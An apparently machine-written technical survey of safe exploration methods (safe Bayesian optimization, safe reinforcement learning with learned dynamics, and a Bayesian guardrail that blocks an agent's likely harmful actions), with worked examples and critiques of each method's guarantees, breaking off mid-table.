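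The measurements can sometimes reveal a limit that is too low, because two results should never differ by more than $L\,|x-x'|+2E$. But the steepest part of the function may lie just outside the region the robot has tried. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, describe a system that multiplies its distance from a target state by $a$ at every step. The distance shrinks towards zero when $a=0.9999$ but grows without bound when $a=1.0001$. An engineer who estimates the slope from well-behaved settings will underestimate it at the edge of stability, where the safety decision matters most.

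The noise limit can fail too, since Gaussian noise is unbounded. If its standard deviation is 0.05, a reading is more than 0.1 too high in 2.3% of trials, and the chance of at least one such reading in 20 trials is 37%. LoSBO never removes a gain it has certified as safe, so one inflated reading can leave an unsafe gain on the permitted list for the rest of the search. Most inflated readings will do no harm, because the function is usually less steep than the limit allows.

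Engineers cannot estimate the slope from trials on the machine, because those trials would already have to be safe. In a shorter 2025 paper, Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* adds sensitivity analysis and calls finding the limit in practice "not trivial". Tokmak and colleagues consider the slope about as hard to estimate as the norm.

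That may be true of estimation from data, but an engineer can at least understand what a slope limit means for a machine and argue about whether it is plausible. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends LoSBO to several safety requirements, each of which needs its own slope limit, so the task grows with the number of constraints.

### Estimating the norm from the trials

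Measurements alone give only a lower limit on the norm. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, tried to get an upper limit by generating rougher functions that also fit the data. PACSBO works in three steps:

1. A neural network predicts the norm from the norm of the posterior mean and from how densely the trials cover the inputs. Its training data come from artificial functions with known norms.
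2. The computer generates many random functions that match the measurements up to noise. Each one includes extra kernel bumps with random positions and heights, so the functions differ between the measured inputs.
3. If the prediction exceeds the average norm of these functions plus a statistical margin, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise it generates more functions, and if the prediction is still too low, multiplies it by a safety factor.

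The method replaces the known bound on the norm with the assumption that the average norm of the random functions, over infinitely many of them, is at least the true norm. In an example with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable prediction was 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

Much of the 5.71 comes from the settings. Each random function had 100 bumps with heights between −1 and 1. If the heights are all independent and uniform, the function has a root-mean-square norm of about 5.8 before any fitting to data. In another test, Tokmak and colleagues limited the heights to 0.04, which lowers the root-mean-square norm to 0.23, below the true norm of 2. SafeOpt with an assumed norm of 0.4 made unsafe queries. PACSBO stayed safe, but its statistical check no longer protected it, so it had to rely on the neural network's prediction, which has no guarantee.

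The 2024 paper bounds the norm but leaves a safety proof for the whole search to later work. The 2025 paper provides that proof under a different assumption, that the true norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, sorts their norms and discards nearly 80 of the highest. It then uses the next highest norm or the neural network's prediction, whichever is higher.

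With these settings, the theorem gives 99% confidence that the estimate is high enough with probability at least 90%. Accounting for measurement noise lowers the bound slightly, so the search is safe with probability at least 89%. Real-β-SafeOpt was tested with a target of 99%, but it needed the norm to be known in advance.

Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, and it was too low for only two of them. This is a weak test of the assumption because the test functions were random sums of kernel bumps, like the functions used to compute the estimate. The estimate also used 500 bumps per function, which corresponds to a norm of about 13 before fitting, higher than any norm in the test.

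Tokmak and colleagues compared their algorithm more extensively with SafeOpt. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt was unsafe with an assumed norm of 1 and failed to find the best input in the available time with an assumed norm of 25. The new algorithm found it safely. They also trained control policies for six simulated tasks, changed the simulations, for instance by adding wind to a lunar lander, and used the algorithms to adjust the policies. Their algorithm improved all six policies without a violation. SafeOpt often crashed with a low assumed norm and mostly explored little or stopped early with a high one.

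Part of this improvement comes from estimating a separate norm for small cubes around each trial, which lets the algorithm use a finer grid of candidate inputs. In the tasks with six and eight parameters, SafeOpt hardly explored, even with a low norm, because its grid was so coarse. On a real pendulum, the new algorithm improved a balancing controller over 30 trials, all of them safe.

Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption amounts to a prior on the unknown function. A real machine has one fixed function, not one sampled from the computer's random generator. If its score has a narrow cliff and a norm of 40, nearly all the random functions will have much smaller norms, and generating more of them will not help. Measurements near the cliff would raise the estimate, but the robot has to avoid those trials. The 2025 algorithm also uses the estimated norm in place of a slope limit.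 A low estimate therefore makes the confidence band too narrow and the certified range around each trial too wide.

Fiedler and Tokmak later worked together on a better estimator of the RKHS norm. The method in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) samples a function on finer and finer grids, computes the norm of the smoothest function through each set of points, and extrapolates these norms to an infinitely fine grid. For one sine wave with a true norm of 64.69, the estimate was 64.73 and the estimated upper bound was 65.03. Across the tests with a known norm, the upper bound was below the true norm only once, by about 0.002%.

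But the method needs noise-free measurements, and every input it measures must be safe to try. It used up to 513 grid points for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. A simulator can supply these measurements, but the method then gives the norm for the simulated machine rather than the real one. The function must also be somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and the method does not yet cover the squared exponential kernel.

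### Becoming more cautious after a violation

In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) drop the requirement that every trial be safe. The user chooses a number of trials $T$ and the share $\alpha$ of them that may be unsafe. They use online conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's error bars according to how often earlier ones failed.

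Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, keeps a running score $a_t$ of how far the violations exceed the permitted rate. After each trial it updates the score by

$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha'),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ sets the size of the steps, and $\alpha'$ is a slightly stricter target than $\alpha$. The score determines the confidence width. At a score of 0 or less, $\beta$ is 0 and the algorithm trusts the posterior mean. At 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.67, and at 0.95 it is 1.96. From a score of 1 upward it is infinite, so the algorithm may use only the starting inputs, which the user knows to be safe.

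In a search with 100 trials, a 10% target, $\eta=2$ and a starting score of 0, the stricter target $\alpha'$ is 0.086. One violation raises the score to 1.83, and each safe trial lowers it by 0.17. The robot therefore uses its known safe gain for the next five trials. After that, if there are no more violations, $\beta$ falls from 2.2 to 1.3 to 0.9 over successive trials, and the robot starts to explore again.

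The guarantee follows from a count. Suppose the last violation happened at trial $t$. The score must have been below 1 at that point, because otherwise the robot would have been using a known safe input. By the update rule, the number of earlier violations was then less than $\alpha'(t-1)+(1-a_1)/\eta$. Including the last one, and using $t\le T$, the total is less than

$$\alpha'(T-1)+\frac{1-a_1}{\eta}+1 .$$

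Zhang and colleagues choose $\alpha'$ so that this equals $\alpha T$. The argument does not depend on the kernel, the norm or the smoothness of the function. A bad kernel may cause more violations early on and make the robot spend more time at its starting inputs, but it cannot raise the final violation rate above the target.

Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for any positive target, but the count works only if $\alpha'$ is nonnegative. With $\eta=2$ and a starting score of 0, a 1% target needs at least 150 trials. A 1% target over 20 trials would permit no violations, and no method can guarantee that for an arbitrary function unless the robot stays where it started.

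In the main test of a wrong kernel, the assumed length scale was three times the true one. The search had 20 trials and a target violation rate of 10%. SAFE-BOCP kept its average violation rate below 10% with both the right and the wrong kernel. SafeOpt had no violations when the kernel was right and the assumed norm was high enough, but it exceeded the target with the wrong kernel.

With the right kernel, SAFE-BOCP's final choice achieved about 84.5% of the best possible value, compared with about 83% for SafeOpt. With the wrong kernel, SAFE-BOCP achieved about 87.5%, and SafeOpt did better only by making unsafe trials.

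With only 20 trials, the search may not recover from an early violation. If the score starts at 0, a violation on the first trial causes the update rule to keep the search at its starting inputs for the other 19.

A second version handles noisy measurements by counting a trial as unsafe unless its result clears the threshold by a margin. For 25 trials, Gaussian noise and 90% reliability, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. Some safe trials will be counted as unsafe, but this only makes the search more cautious. The method requires independent errors and a known upper bound on how often large errors occur.

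### A low violation rate and no violations

SafeOpt and LoSBO are designed to prevent every violation, while SAFE-BOCP limits how many occur. If each of 20 trials had an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, a search would avoid any violation only 12% of the time. That risk may be acceptable for a film recommender, one of Zhang and colleagues' test cases, where "unsafe" means the user rates a film below 4 out of 5. But a robot destroyed by its first crash would have no later trials to lower its average violation rate.

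The count also treats scores of −0.01 and −5 as equally bad, and it doesn't show how the violations are distributed among patients. In a trial with 1,000 patients, a 1% rate permits ten violations. If all ten occur in a group of 50 patients, the rate in that group is 20%. The overall rate would conceal this, much as the pooled harm rate in the hazard example concealed the danger in context B.

Some methods fall between the two kinds of guarantee by allowing the search up to a fixed number of failures, which suits machines that can withstand a few crashes. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work of this kind offered no formal safety guarantee.

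SAFE-BOCP still needs a safe fallback and accurate feedback. If oil on the warehouse floor makes the starting gain unsafe, returning to it no longer stops the violations, and the algorithm can no longer limit their rate. If a sensor misses half of the violations, the true rate can be about twice the target.

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026) consider a medical trial in which a new drug must not do much worse than standard care for more than a set share of patients. Feedback on this requirement is missing because nobody can observe how a patient on the new drug would have fared under standard care. Avery and colleagues therefore use the records of patients under standard care to compute an upper bound on the missing outcome, and lower the permitted violation rate to allow for cases where that bound fails.

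The records must then resemble the new patients. If the records come from one hospital and the trial takes place at another where patients are older, the researchers can give more weight to the records of older patients. This corrects for age, but not for a difference between the hospitals that nobody recorded.

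## Safe exploration with learned dynamics

The warehouse robot can test a steering gain of 0.5 and then one of 0.6 without trying the values in between. But an agent that explores a physical space has to travel to each place it wants to measure, and every action changes where it can go next. A step that is safe in itself can leave the agent in a state from which every further move is dangerous.

Early methods assumed that the agent knew where its actions lead and only had to learn which states are dangerous. Later methods also learn the dynamics, the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action.

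### A safe way back

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to agents that have to move from state to state. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to a known next state $f(s,a)$. The agent must visit only states whose safety score $r(s)$ is at least $h$, but it doesn't know the function $r$.

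Suppose the warehouse floor has six cells, with A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F below them. The robot can drive left and right within a row. One ramp leads down from B to E and another leads up from F to C, and both are too steep to drive the other way. The safety score is the floor's grip, which the robot can measure only in the cell where it stands. The robot starts in the top row, which it knows to be safe. From its measurements there, it can also certify E as safe, but not yet D or F.

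The ramp from B is a safe step to a safe cell. But the only exits from E lead to D and F, either of which might be covered in oil. SafeMDP rules out this step by requiring two further properties besides a sufficient safety score. A state is reachable if the agent can get there in one step from its current set $S$:

$$R^{\text{reach}}(S)=S\cup\{\,s:\ s=f(s',a)\text{ for some }s'\in S\text{ and some action }a\,\}.$$

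It is returnable if the agent can get back to $S$ without leaving the certified states $C$. One step of the return is

$$R^{\text{ret}}(C,S)=S\cup\{\,s\in C:\ f(s,a)\in S\text{ for some action }a\,\},$$

and repeating the operation adds states with longer ways back. E is reachable but not returnable, so the robot stays in the top row. It can measure the grip at C more accurately, which also provides information about the neighbouring cell F. If this certifies F, the robot has a safe route back from E through F and C, and may take the ramp.

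Like SafeOpt, SafeMDP uses a Gaussian process and a Lipschitz bound to certify states as safe. It then takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain state whose measurement might certify new states. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach and return from, up to a chosen accuracy. The theorem requires a bound on the norm of the safety function and uses the same very wide confidence band as the original SafeOpt proof.

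SafeMDP was tested in simulation on a map of a real area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, with a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave. It explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe action. A version that ignored whether the rover could return soon got stuck. Another version, which checked only whether the map allowed a return and not whether the slopes were safe, drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action.

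The experiment replaced the theorem's confidence width with a constant, $\beta=2$. In Turchetta and colleagues' notation, the band extends $\sqrt\beta$ standard deviations on each side, which taken literally is only 1.41. A move that was only just certified as safe would then have about an 8% posterior chance of violating the safety threshold. The rover had some extra protection because it could climb 30° slopes and the threshold was set at 25°.

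The test used real terrain rather than a sample from the prior, so it gives some evidence about whether the kernel suits such terrain. But Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the kernel's settings to get both safety and good exploration. An operator could do this beforehand on similar terrain, though the new area might be rougher. Turchetta and colleagues also assumed that every permitted move ended exactly where the model predicted, so the test did not cover a rover that slips.

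### Braking distances and skids

In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) replaced the grid with continuous motion. The agent knows its own dynamics but not where the obstacles are. It plans a path that stays in the certified region, reaches a measurement point and returns to a known safe set, all within a fixed time. For a car, the safe set may include any place where it can stand still, so a safe return can mean braking in time.

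The agent may measure anywhere on such a path where the confidence band is at least $\epsilon$ wide. Each such measurement yields at least a fixed amount of information. Under the usual conditions on the kernel, the total available information grows too slowly for this to continue forever, so exploration ends after a finite number of measurements. To prove that exploration also covers the whole safely reachable region, Prajapat and colleagues have to exclude some systems, such as a pendulum that can only rotate counterclockwise and can no longer turn back once it is close enough to detect an obstacle.

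In simulations on ten random environments with four runs each, all three versions of the method explored the full safely reachable area without a violation. The versions that planned a new path after each measurement were faster than the one that always returned to the safe set first. A simulated car also found its way around obstacles in three harder environments, using up to 146 measurements and at most 0.26 seconds of computation per plan.

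For the 40-run comparison, Prajapat and colleagues drew the constraint functions from a Gaussian process, the kind of model the agent assumes. The results therefore show that the planner works, but they don't show how it performs with a wrong kernel. A mistake in the dynamics could be more dangerous. If oil doubles the car's braking distance, the car may hit an obstacle on a path that was planned to end in a safe stop.

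In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) allow for skids by giving each action several possible outcomes. A state counts as safe to enter only if the agent can get there without risking a state that is unsafe or has no guaranteed way back. If the robot might skid down the ramp to E while driving from B to C, it must first confirm that it can get back from E. Shinde and colleagues demonstrated the approach in simulation and on a real robot arm handling unfamiliar objects. They still assume that the agent knows the probability of each outcome, so an unexpectedly slippery surface can invalidate the safety calculation.

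### The risk of a single action

A robot can learn from experience how likely each action is to lead to each state. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that can see which nearby states are unsafe but is unsure where its actions lead. The agent keeps a Dirichlet posterior over these probabilities for every state and action.

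Before acting, the agent estimates the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next $m$ steps. It assumes that after the action in question it will always choose whatever seems safest. Unsafe states have a risk of 1, and the agent works backwards from them:

$$\bar\rho^{\,n+1}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}\bar\rho^{\,n}(s',a'),$$

where $\bar p$ is the posterior mean. Looking ahead can reveal dead ends. If D and F are both unsafe and the robot has to keep moving, the ramp to E has a one-step risk of 0 and a two-step risk of 1. The agent will miss a dead end that lies beyond its horizon, and the horizon cannot exceed the distance it can see.

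The estimate uses only the posterior mean, so Mitta and colleagues also approximate the variance of the risk. They linearize the risk around the posterior mean, which makes its mean and variance easy to compute. Cantelli's inequality then gives an upper bound on the risk, because a random variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ exceeds $\mu+\lambda$ with probability at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda^2)$. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 4.36 standard deviations above the mean.

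If a jam counts as unsafe, the short route's posterior after ten trips gives a mean risk of 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.11. The long route never jams, so the risk is the same over any horizon. Cantelli's inequality gives a 95% upper bound of 0.72, while the exact 95% quantile is 0.44. The inequality is loose because it has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance.

The two moments are exact in this example, but they become approximate when the risk involves products of unknown probabilities. If the long route were closed, the computed two-step risk would be 0.302, compared with an exact posterior mean of 0.297. Mitta and colleagues prove convergence results for their approximations and describe the resulting bound as approximate.

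This extra caution does not protect against a bad prior. With the overconfident engineer's prior of $(1,1,98)$, the same ten trips give an upper bound of 0.09 on the jam risk, less than half the true rate of 0.2. The calculation also assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action, but the agent may take the same risk again at the next opportunity. At the true rate, a robot that takes the short route ten times has an 89% chance of at least one jam.

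### Enforcing the constraint on every sampled model

A table of transition counts won't work for a race car, whose position and speed vary continuously. Vignola and colleagues learn an unknown function $f^\star$ instead:

$$x_{t+1}=f^\star(x_t,a_t)+w_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action and $w_t$ random noise. Write $J_c(\pi,f)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ in an episode of $T$ steps under dynamics $f$. Full protection would require a cost of at most $d$ under every function in the Gaussian process's confidence band. Finding the worst of infinitely many functions is generally intractable, and earlier methods fell back on heuristics.

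Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL) replaces this infinite ambiguity set with $M$ functions drawn at random from the Gaussian process prior. As data arrive, it clips each function to the current confidence band. The chosen policy must then satisfy

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta\quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M .$$

The safety proof needs just one of these functions to be close to the truth, and the agent doesn't have to know which. Suppose one function is within $\zeta$ of $f^\star$ in each of the $d_x$ state variables, everywhere. At each step the two then predict states at most $\zeta\sqrt{d_x}$ apart, or $\zeta\sqrt{d_x}/\sigma_w$ standard deviations of the noise. The rest of the episode can cost at most $TC_{\max}$, where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step. Adding up the possible differences over $T$ steps gives

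$$\Delta_\zeta=\frac{\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

A policy that stays this far below the limit under the close function stays within the limit under the true dynamics.

This argument differs from the one for an ensemble of posterior samples, where the true model was one more random draw. Here $f^\star$ is fixed and need not resemble a typical sample. Vignola and colleagues get a guarantee for every such function with norm at most $B$, provided that

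$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)} .$$

The quantity $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function from the zero-mean process stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. The term $B^2/2$ accounts for the lower probability of drawing a function near one with a larger norm.

The required number of functions can be very large. In an episode of 100 steps with two state variables, a cost of at most 1 per step and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, $\zeta$ has to be less than about 0.00007 if the starting policy is 10 below the cost limit. With a norm of only 1, a kernel variance of 1 and $\delta=0.05$, the formula then requires more than 2.5 billion functions. The real requirement is higher because this figure only accounts for matching the truth at a single point. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large, but report that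 far fewer samples are enough in practice, and they used 30 in their Gaussian process experiments.

### The conditions and the exploration rule

The theorems rest on five assumptions:

- The noise is independent and Gaussian. Weaker conditions on its tails are possible, but the number of episodes needed can then grow exponentially with their length.
- The agent starts with an estimate of the dynamics and a valid bound $B$ on the norm of that estimate's error.
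- At least one policy stays below the cost limit by a fixed margin under every model the agent initially considers possible.
- The initial estimate and the kernel change at a limited rate.
- The most that $N$ observations can reveal about the function, raised to the third power, grows more slowly than $N$. Squared exponential and sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels satisfy this condition when the inputs are suitably bounded.

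The first three are enough to guarantee that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode. With the other two, Vignola and colleagues also prove that exploration ends and that the final policy is nearly optimal. As with SafeOpt, the final policy is compared only with policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones.

Many algorithms encourage exploration by adding a reward bonus for visiting uncertain states, but the size of the bonus needs tuning. SBSRL instead requires the total uncertainty along the planned path to exceed a threshold. Among the policies that satisfy this requirement and the safety constraints, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If the safe policy with the highest predicted reward already meets the threshold, the requirement doesn't affect which policy is chosen. Exploration stops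 when no safe policy meets the threshold.

The method does not check returnability. It works in episodes, and someone puts the robot back at the start after each one. A dead end therefore matters only for the cost the robot incurs there before the episode ends. Vignola and colleagues name learning without resets as future work because manual resets are hard in practice.

### Violations and returns in the experiments

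The first experiments used two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart, with five random seeds each. SBSRL stayed within the cost limit in every episode and achieved nearly optimal returns. A version that enforced the limit only on the average model violated it in both tasks. In the pendulum task, SBSRL also found a good policy sooner than ActSafe, an earlier algorithm that spent its first three or five episodes only exploring.

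Vignola and colleagues also compared three ways of sampling the dynamics. Returns are negative because the reward is a penalty, so values closer to zero are better.

| Sampling method | Return, pendulum | Return, cart and pole | Average worst violation, cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions from the prior, clipped | −190.3 | −274.8 | 0 |
| New functions from the posterior each episode, clipped | −195.6 | −275.1 | 0.025 |
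| Independent draws at every step | −185.5 | −274.8 | 0 |

No method had a violation in the pendulum task. The reported average and standard deviation for the one nonzero entry imply that only one of the five seeds exceeded the limit, by about 0.13.

The main experiments used independent draws at every step, which the theorem does not cover. The planner also gave violations a fixed penalty instead of ruling them out. The absence of violations therefore supports the method as implemented more than the theorem.

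For larger problems, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks, which they trained on logged data before the agent began to act. They tested this on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every run, while a standard algorithm without safety constraints violated it in some tasks. If the 25 runs were independent, seeing no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 11% at 95% confidence. The runs were not fully independent, because each group of five started from the same pretrained networks.

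The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact with the tyres. A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 transitions, or about seven minutes of driving. SBSRL then learned on the real car for 75 episodes, with three seeds. It improved on the starting policy and stayed within the cost limit, while the version that used only the average prediction incurred higher costs. Three successful runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

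### When every sampled model is wrong

If too few functions are sampled, there may be none close to the true dynamics. Vignola and colleagues tested this for the neural-network version by varying the ensemble size in the cart-and-pole task. Five networks were enough to stay safe, and larger ensembles stayed further below the limit with slightly lower returns. This result doesn't establish how many networks a less familiar machine would need.

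More samples will not help if the confidence band is wrong. When the band contains the true dynamics, clipping can only move a sampled function closer to them. But if the wheels slip more than the noise model allows, the band may exclude the true dynamics, and clipping can then move a good sample away from them. Because the algorithm intersects successive bands, as SafeOpt does, later bands cannot restore what an earlier band wrongly excluded.

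Neural networks can be overconfident in a similar way. If the car never drove on a wet floor during the first seven minutes, all five networks may predict normal grip there. The cost constraint then fails to detect the danger. The exploration rule also fails because it measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree, so it registers low uncertainty when they all make the same mistake.

Any single measurement also misses some causes of the car's motion, such as commands that have not yet taken effect, so the researchers gave the networks the five most recent measurements and actions. At 60 measurements per second, these span less than a tenth of a second, which helps with short delays but will barely reveal slow changes such as tyre wear or a weakening battery. The experiments varied the random seeds of the pretraining, but not the noise, the floor or the condition of the car after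 training.

### Dynamics that change

If the floor becomes slippery after months of normal use, old data bias the robot's estimates. Suppose the short route has jammed on 20% of 1,000 trips when an oil leak raises the rate to 50%. The pooled estimate needs another 1,000 trips to reach even 35%. A robot that keeps only its last 100 trips reaches that estimate after about 50 more, but its confidence intervals are always about three times as wide as with 1,000 trips. SBSRL's intersected bands adapt even less well, since they can shrink but never widen.

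A conventional robust agent plans from the start for every change inside a fixed ambiguity set, which avoids relearning but makes the agent more cautious. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposed adapting the set as observations arrive. Its Uncertainty Robust Bellman Equation (URBE) estimates how uncertain the agent is about its worst-case values. The agent receives a bonus for actions with uncertain values, which encourages it to gather data where it may be too cautious.

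The experiments covered a small MDP, a simulated Mars rover and a pole balanced on a cart. For larger problems, the researchers combined URBE with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action. The resulting agent learned less conservative policies, and when the dynamics changed during training it adapted significantly faster than a robust DQN agent. This is direct evidence of how the method handles changing dynamics, which the SafeMDP and SBSRL experiments did not test. But faster adaptation does not limit the harm an agent can do before it detects the change. The paper leaves the method's long-run behaviour to future work.

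## Blocking actions with a bound on the probability of harm

A guardrail checks an agent's proposed actions before they are carried out, without changing the agent's planner. It estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. The true probability is unknown, so Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looked for an estimate that is unlikely to fall below it.

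The setting is broader than a Markov decision process. A theory is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation based on everything observed so far, so it can include hidden causes and slow changes such as a spreading oil leak. Each theory also gives a probability of harm for every action. The agent has a countable list of theories, a prior over them, and a posterior that it updates after each observation.

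Bengio and colleagues assume that one of the theories is right, but nobody knows which. Following the majority of theories fails when the right one is in the minority. Blocking an action whenever any theory predicts harm is safe, but with many theories, at least one will predict harm from any given action. The guardrail therefore considers only the theories that are still plausible.

### The set of plausible theories

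Rank the theories by posterior probability, so that $i_1$ is the most probable given the data $D$. For a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the set contains $i_n$ if

$$P(i_n\mid D)\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{m\le n}P(i_m\mid D).$$

A theory is plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior probability of that theory and all more probable ones. The guardrail blocks an action if the probability of harm exceeds the limit under at least one plausible theory.

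Suppose the warehouse robot is about to take a shortcut through a loading bay it has never entered, and it has three hypotheses about what would happen there.

| Theory | Posterior | Total with all likelier theories | Share of that total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

With $\alpha=0.3$, the set contains A and B, and the bound on the probability of harm is 0.05. With $\alpha=0.1$, it also contains C, and the bound rises to 0.9. The posterior average probability of harm is $0.6\times0.01+0.3\times0.05+0.1\times0.9=0.111$.

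If the limit is 0.1, the guardrail with $\alpha=0.3$ lets the robot into the bay, while one that averaged over the posterior would stop it. Taking the worst case over a set is not always more cautious than averaging. Here, theory C contributes 0.09 of the posterior average of 0.111, but the set with $\alpha=0.3$ excludes it.

### Why the true theory stays in the set

If the set contains the true theory, the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is at least as high as the true harm probability. The proof therefore has to show that the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely to fall very far.

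Let $p(z)$ be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation $z$, and let $m(z)$ be the average of all the theories' probabilities for $z$, weighted by the posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of the truth by $p(z)/m(z)$, so it multiplies the inverse of that posterior by $m(z)/p(z)$. Since $z$ really occurs with probability $p(z)$, the expected multiplier is

$$\sum_z p(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{p(z)}=\sum_z m(z)\ \le\ 1,$$

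where the sum covers the observations that the true theory considers possible. The inverse posterior is therefore a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises in expectation.

For example, suppose an action causes harm 20% of the time, and the only rival theory predicts a rate of 2%. With equal priors, the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability starts at 2. It falls to 1.1 after a harmful outcome and rises to 2.225 after a harmless one, so its expected value after the action is $0.2\times1.1+0.8\times2.225=2$, the same as its starting value.

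By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative supermartingale has a probability of at most $1/k$ of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price that never rises in expectation. If the price had a probability greater than $1/k$ of reaching $k$ times its starting value, an investor could make an expected profit by buying at the start and selling when the price reached that level.

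Setting $k=1/\delta$ shows that the posterior of the truth ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior with probability at most $\delta$. Any theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ belongs to the set, because the total on the right of the definition is never more than 1. If

$$\alpha\ <\ \delta\,P(\text{true theory}),$$

where $P$ is the prior, the true theory therefore stays in the set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$.

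This probability is over repeated histories under one fixed truth, so the result is a coverage guarantee, which ordinary credible regions provide only on average over the prior. The guarantee holds simultaneously for all actions and times, so an agent cannot break it by searching for actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. It also doesn't require independent observations, so the agent may choose its actions in response to earlier results.

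### How small α has to be

If the three theories about the loading bay started with equal priors, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below $0.05/3$, or about 0.017. Setting $\alpha=0.1$ gives a guarantee of just under 70%, and $\alpha=0.3$ gives just under 10%.

With a million equally likely theories, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00000005. The guardrail then blocks an action if it is too likely to cause harm under a theory with a posterior of one in ten million. In an infinite list of theories, the priors must shrink towards zero, so no choice of $\alpha$ is small enough for every theory that might be true.

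The condition cannot be relaxed in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which one possible first observation has probability $\delta$ under the true theory and probability 1 under a rival. After that observation, the two theories make identical predictions. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and $\delta=0.05$, there is a 5% chance that its posterior drops to about 0.0005 and stays there.

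An operator can start the guarantee after a period of supervised operation and treat the posterior at that point as the new prior. If the posterior on the true theory has reached 0.5 by then, $\alpha$ only has to be below 0.025. But the operator would have to know that the theory with the high posterior is the true one.

### The rule for independent data

When the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the guardrail can use a simpler rule. It picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. In the loading bay, the products are 0.006 for A, 0.015 for B and 0.09 for C, so the bound is C's harm probability, 0.9.

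The rule works because the truth eventually has the highest posterior of all theories, provided its prior is positive and the theories make different predictions. From then on, a theory with a lower posterior can only have a higher product if it gives harm a higher probability than the truth does. There is no $\alpha$ to choose. However, the bound only holds after some finite number of observations, which the theorem doesn't specify. The data are also not independent if the agent changes its behaviour as it learns.

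Without independence, dividing the highest product by $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory still gives a bound on the probability of harm. For the loading bay, with equal priors and $\delta=0.05$, this bound is 5.4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The set of plausible theories gives a far more useful bound.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine has a hidden list of the same kind. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions where both lists contain a one, and each payout adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent initially considers all 1,024 possible hidden lists equally likely and favours arms with a high expected reward.

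If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the expected mean reward of the best arm, and an arm whose mean equals the threshold explodes on half of its pulls. Pursuing reward therefore raises the agent's risk of an explosion, which is meant to mimic a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

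The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each of four guardrails and several limits on the probability of harm.

| Guardrail | Harm estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible set | Highest in the set | Few deaths and little reward with small $\alpha$; frequent deaths with $\alpha$ near 1 |
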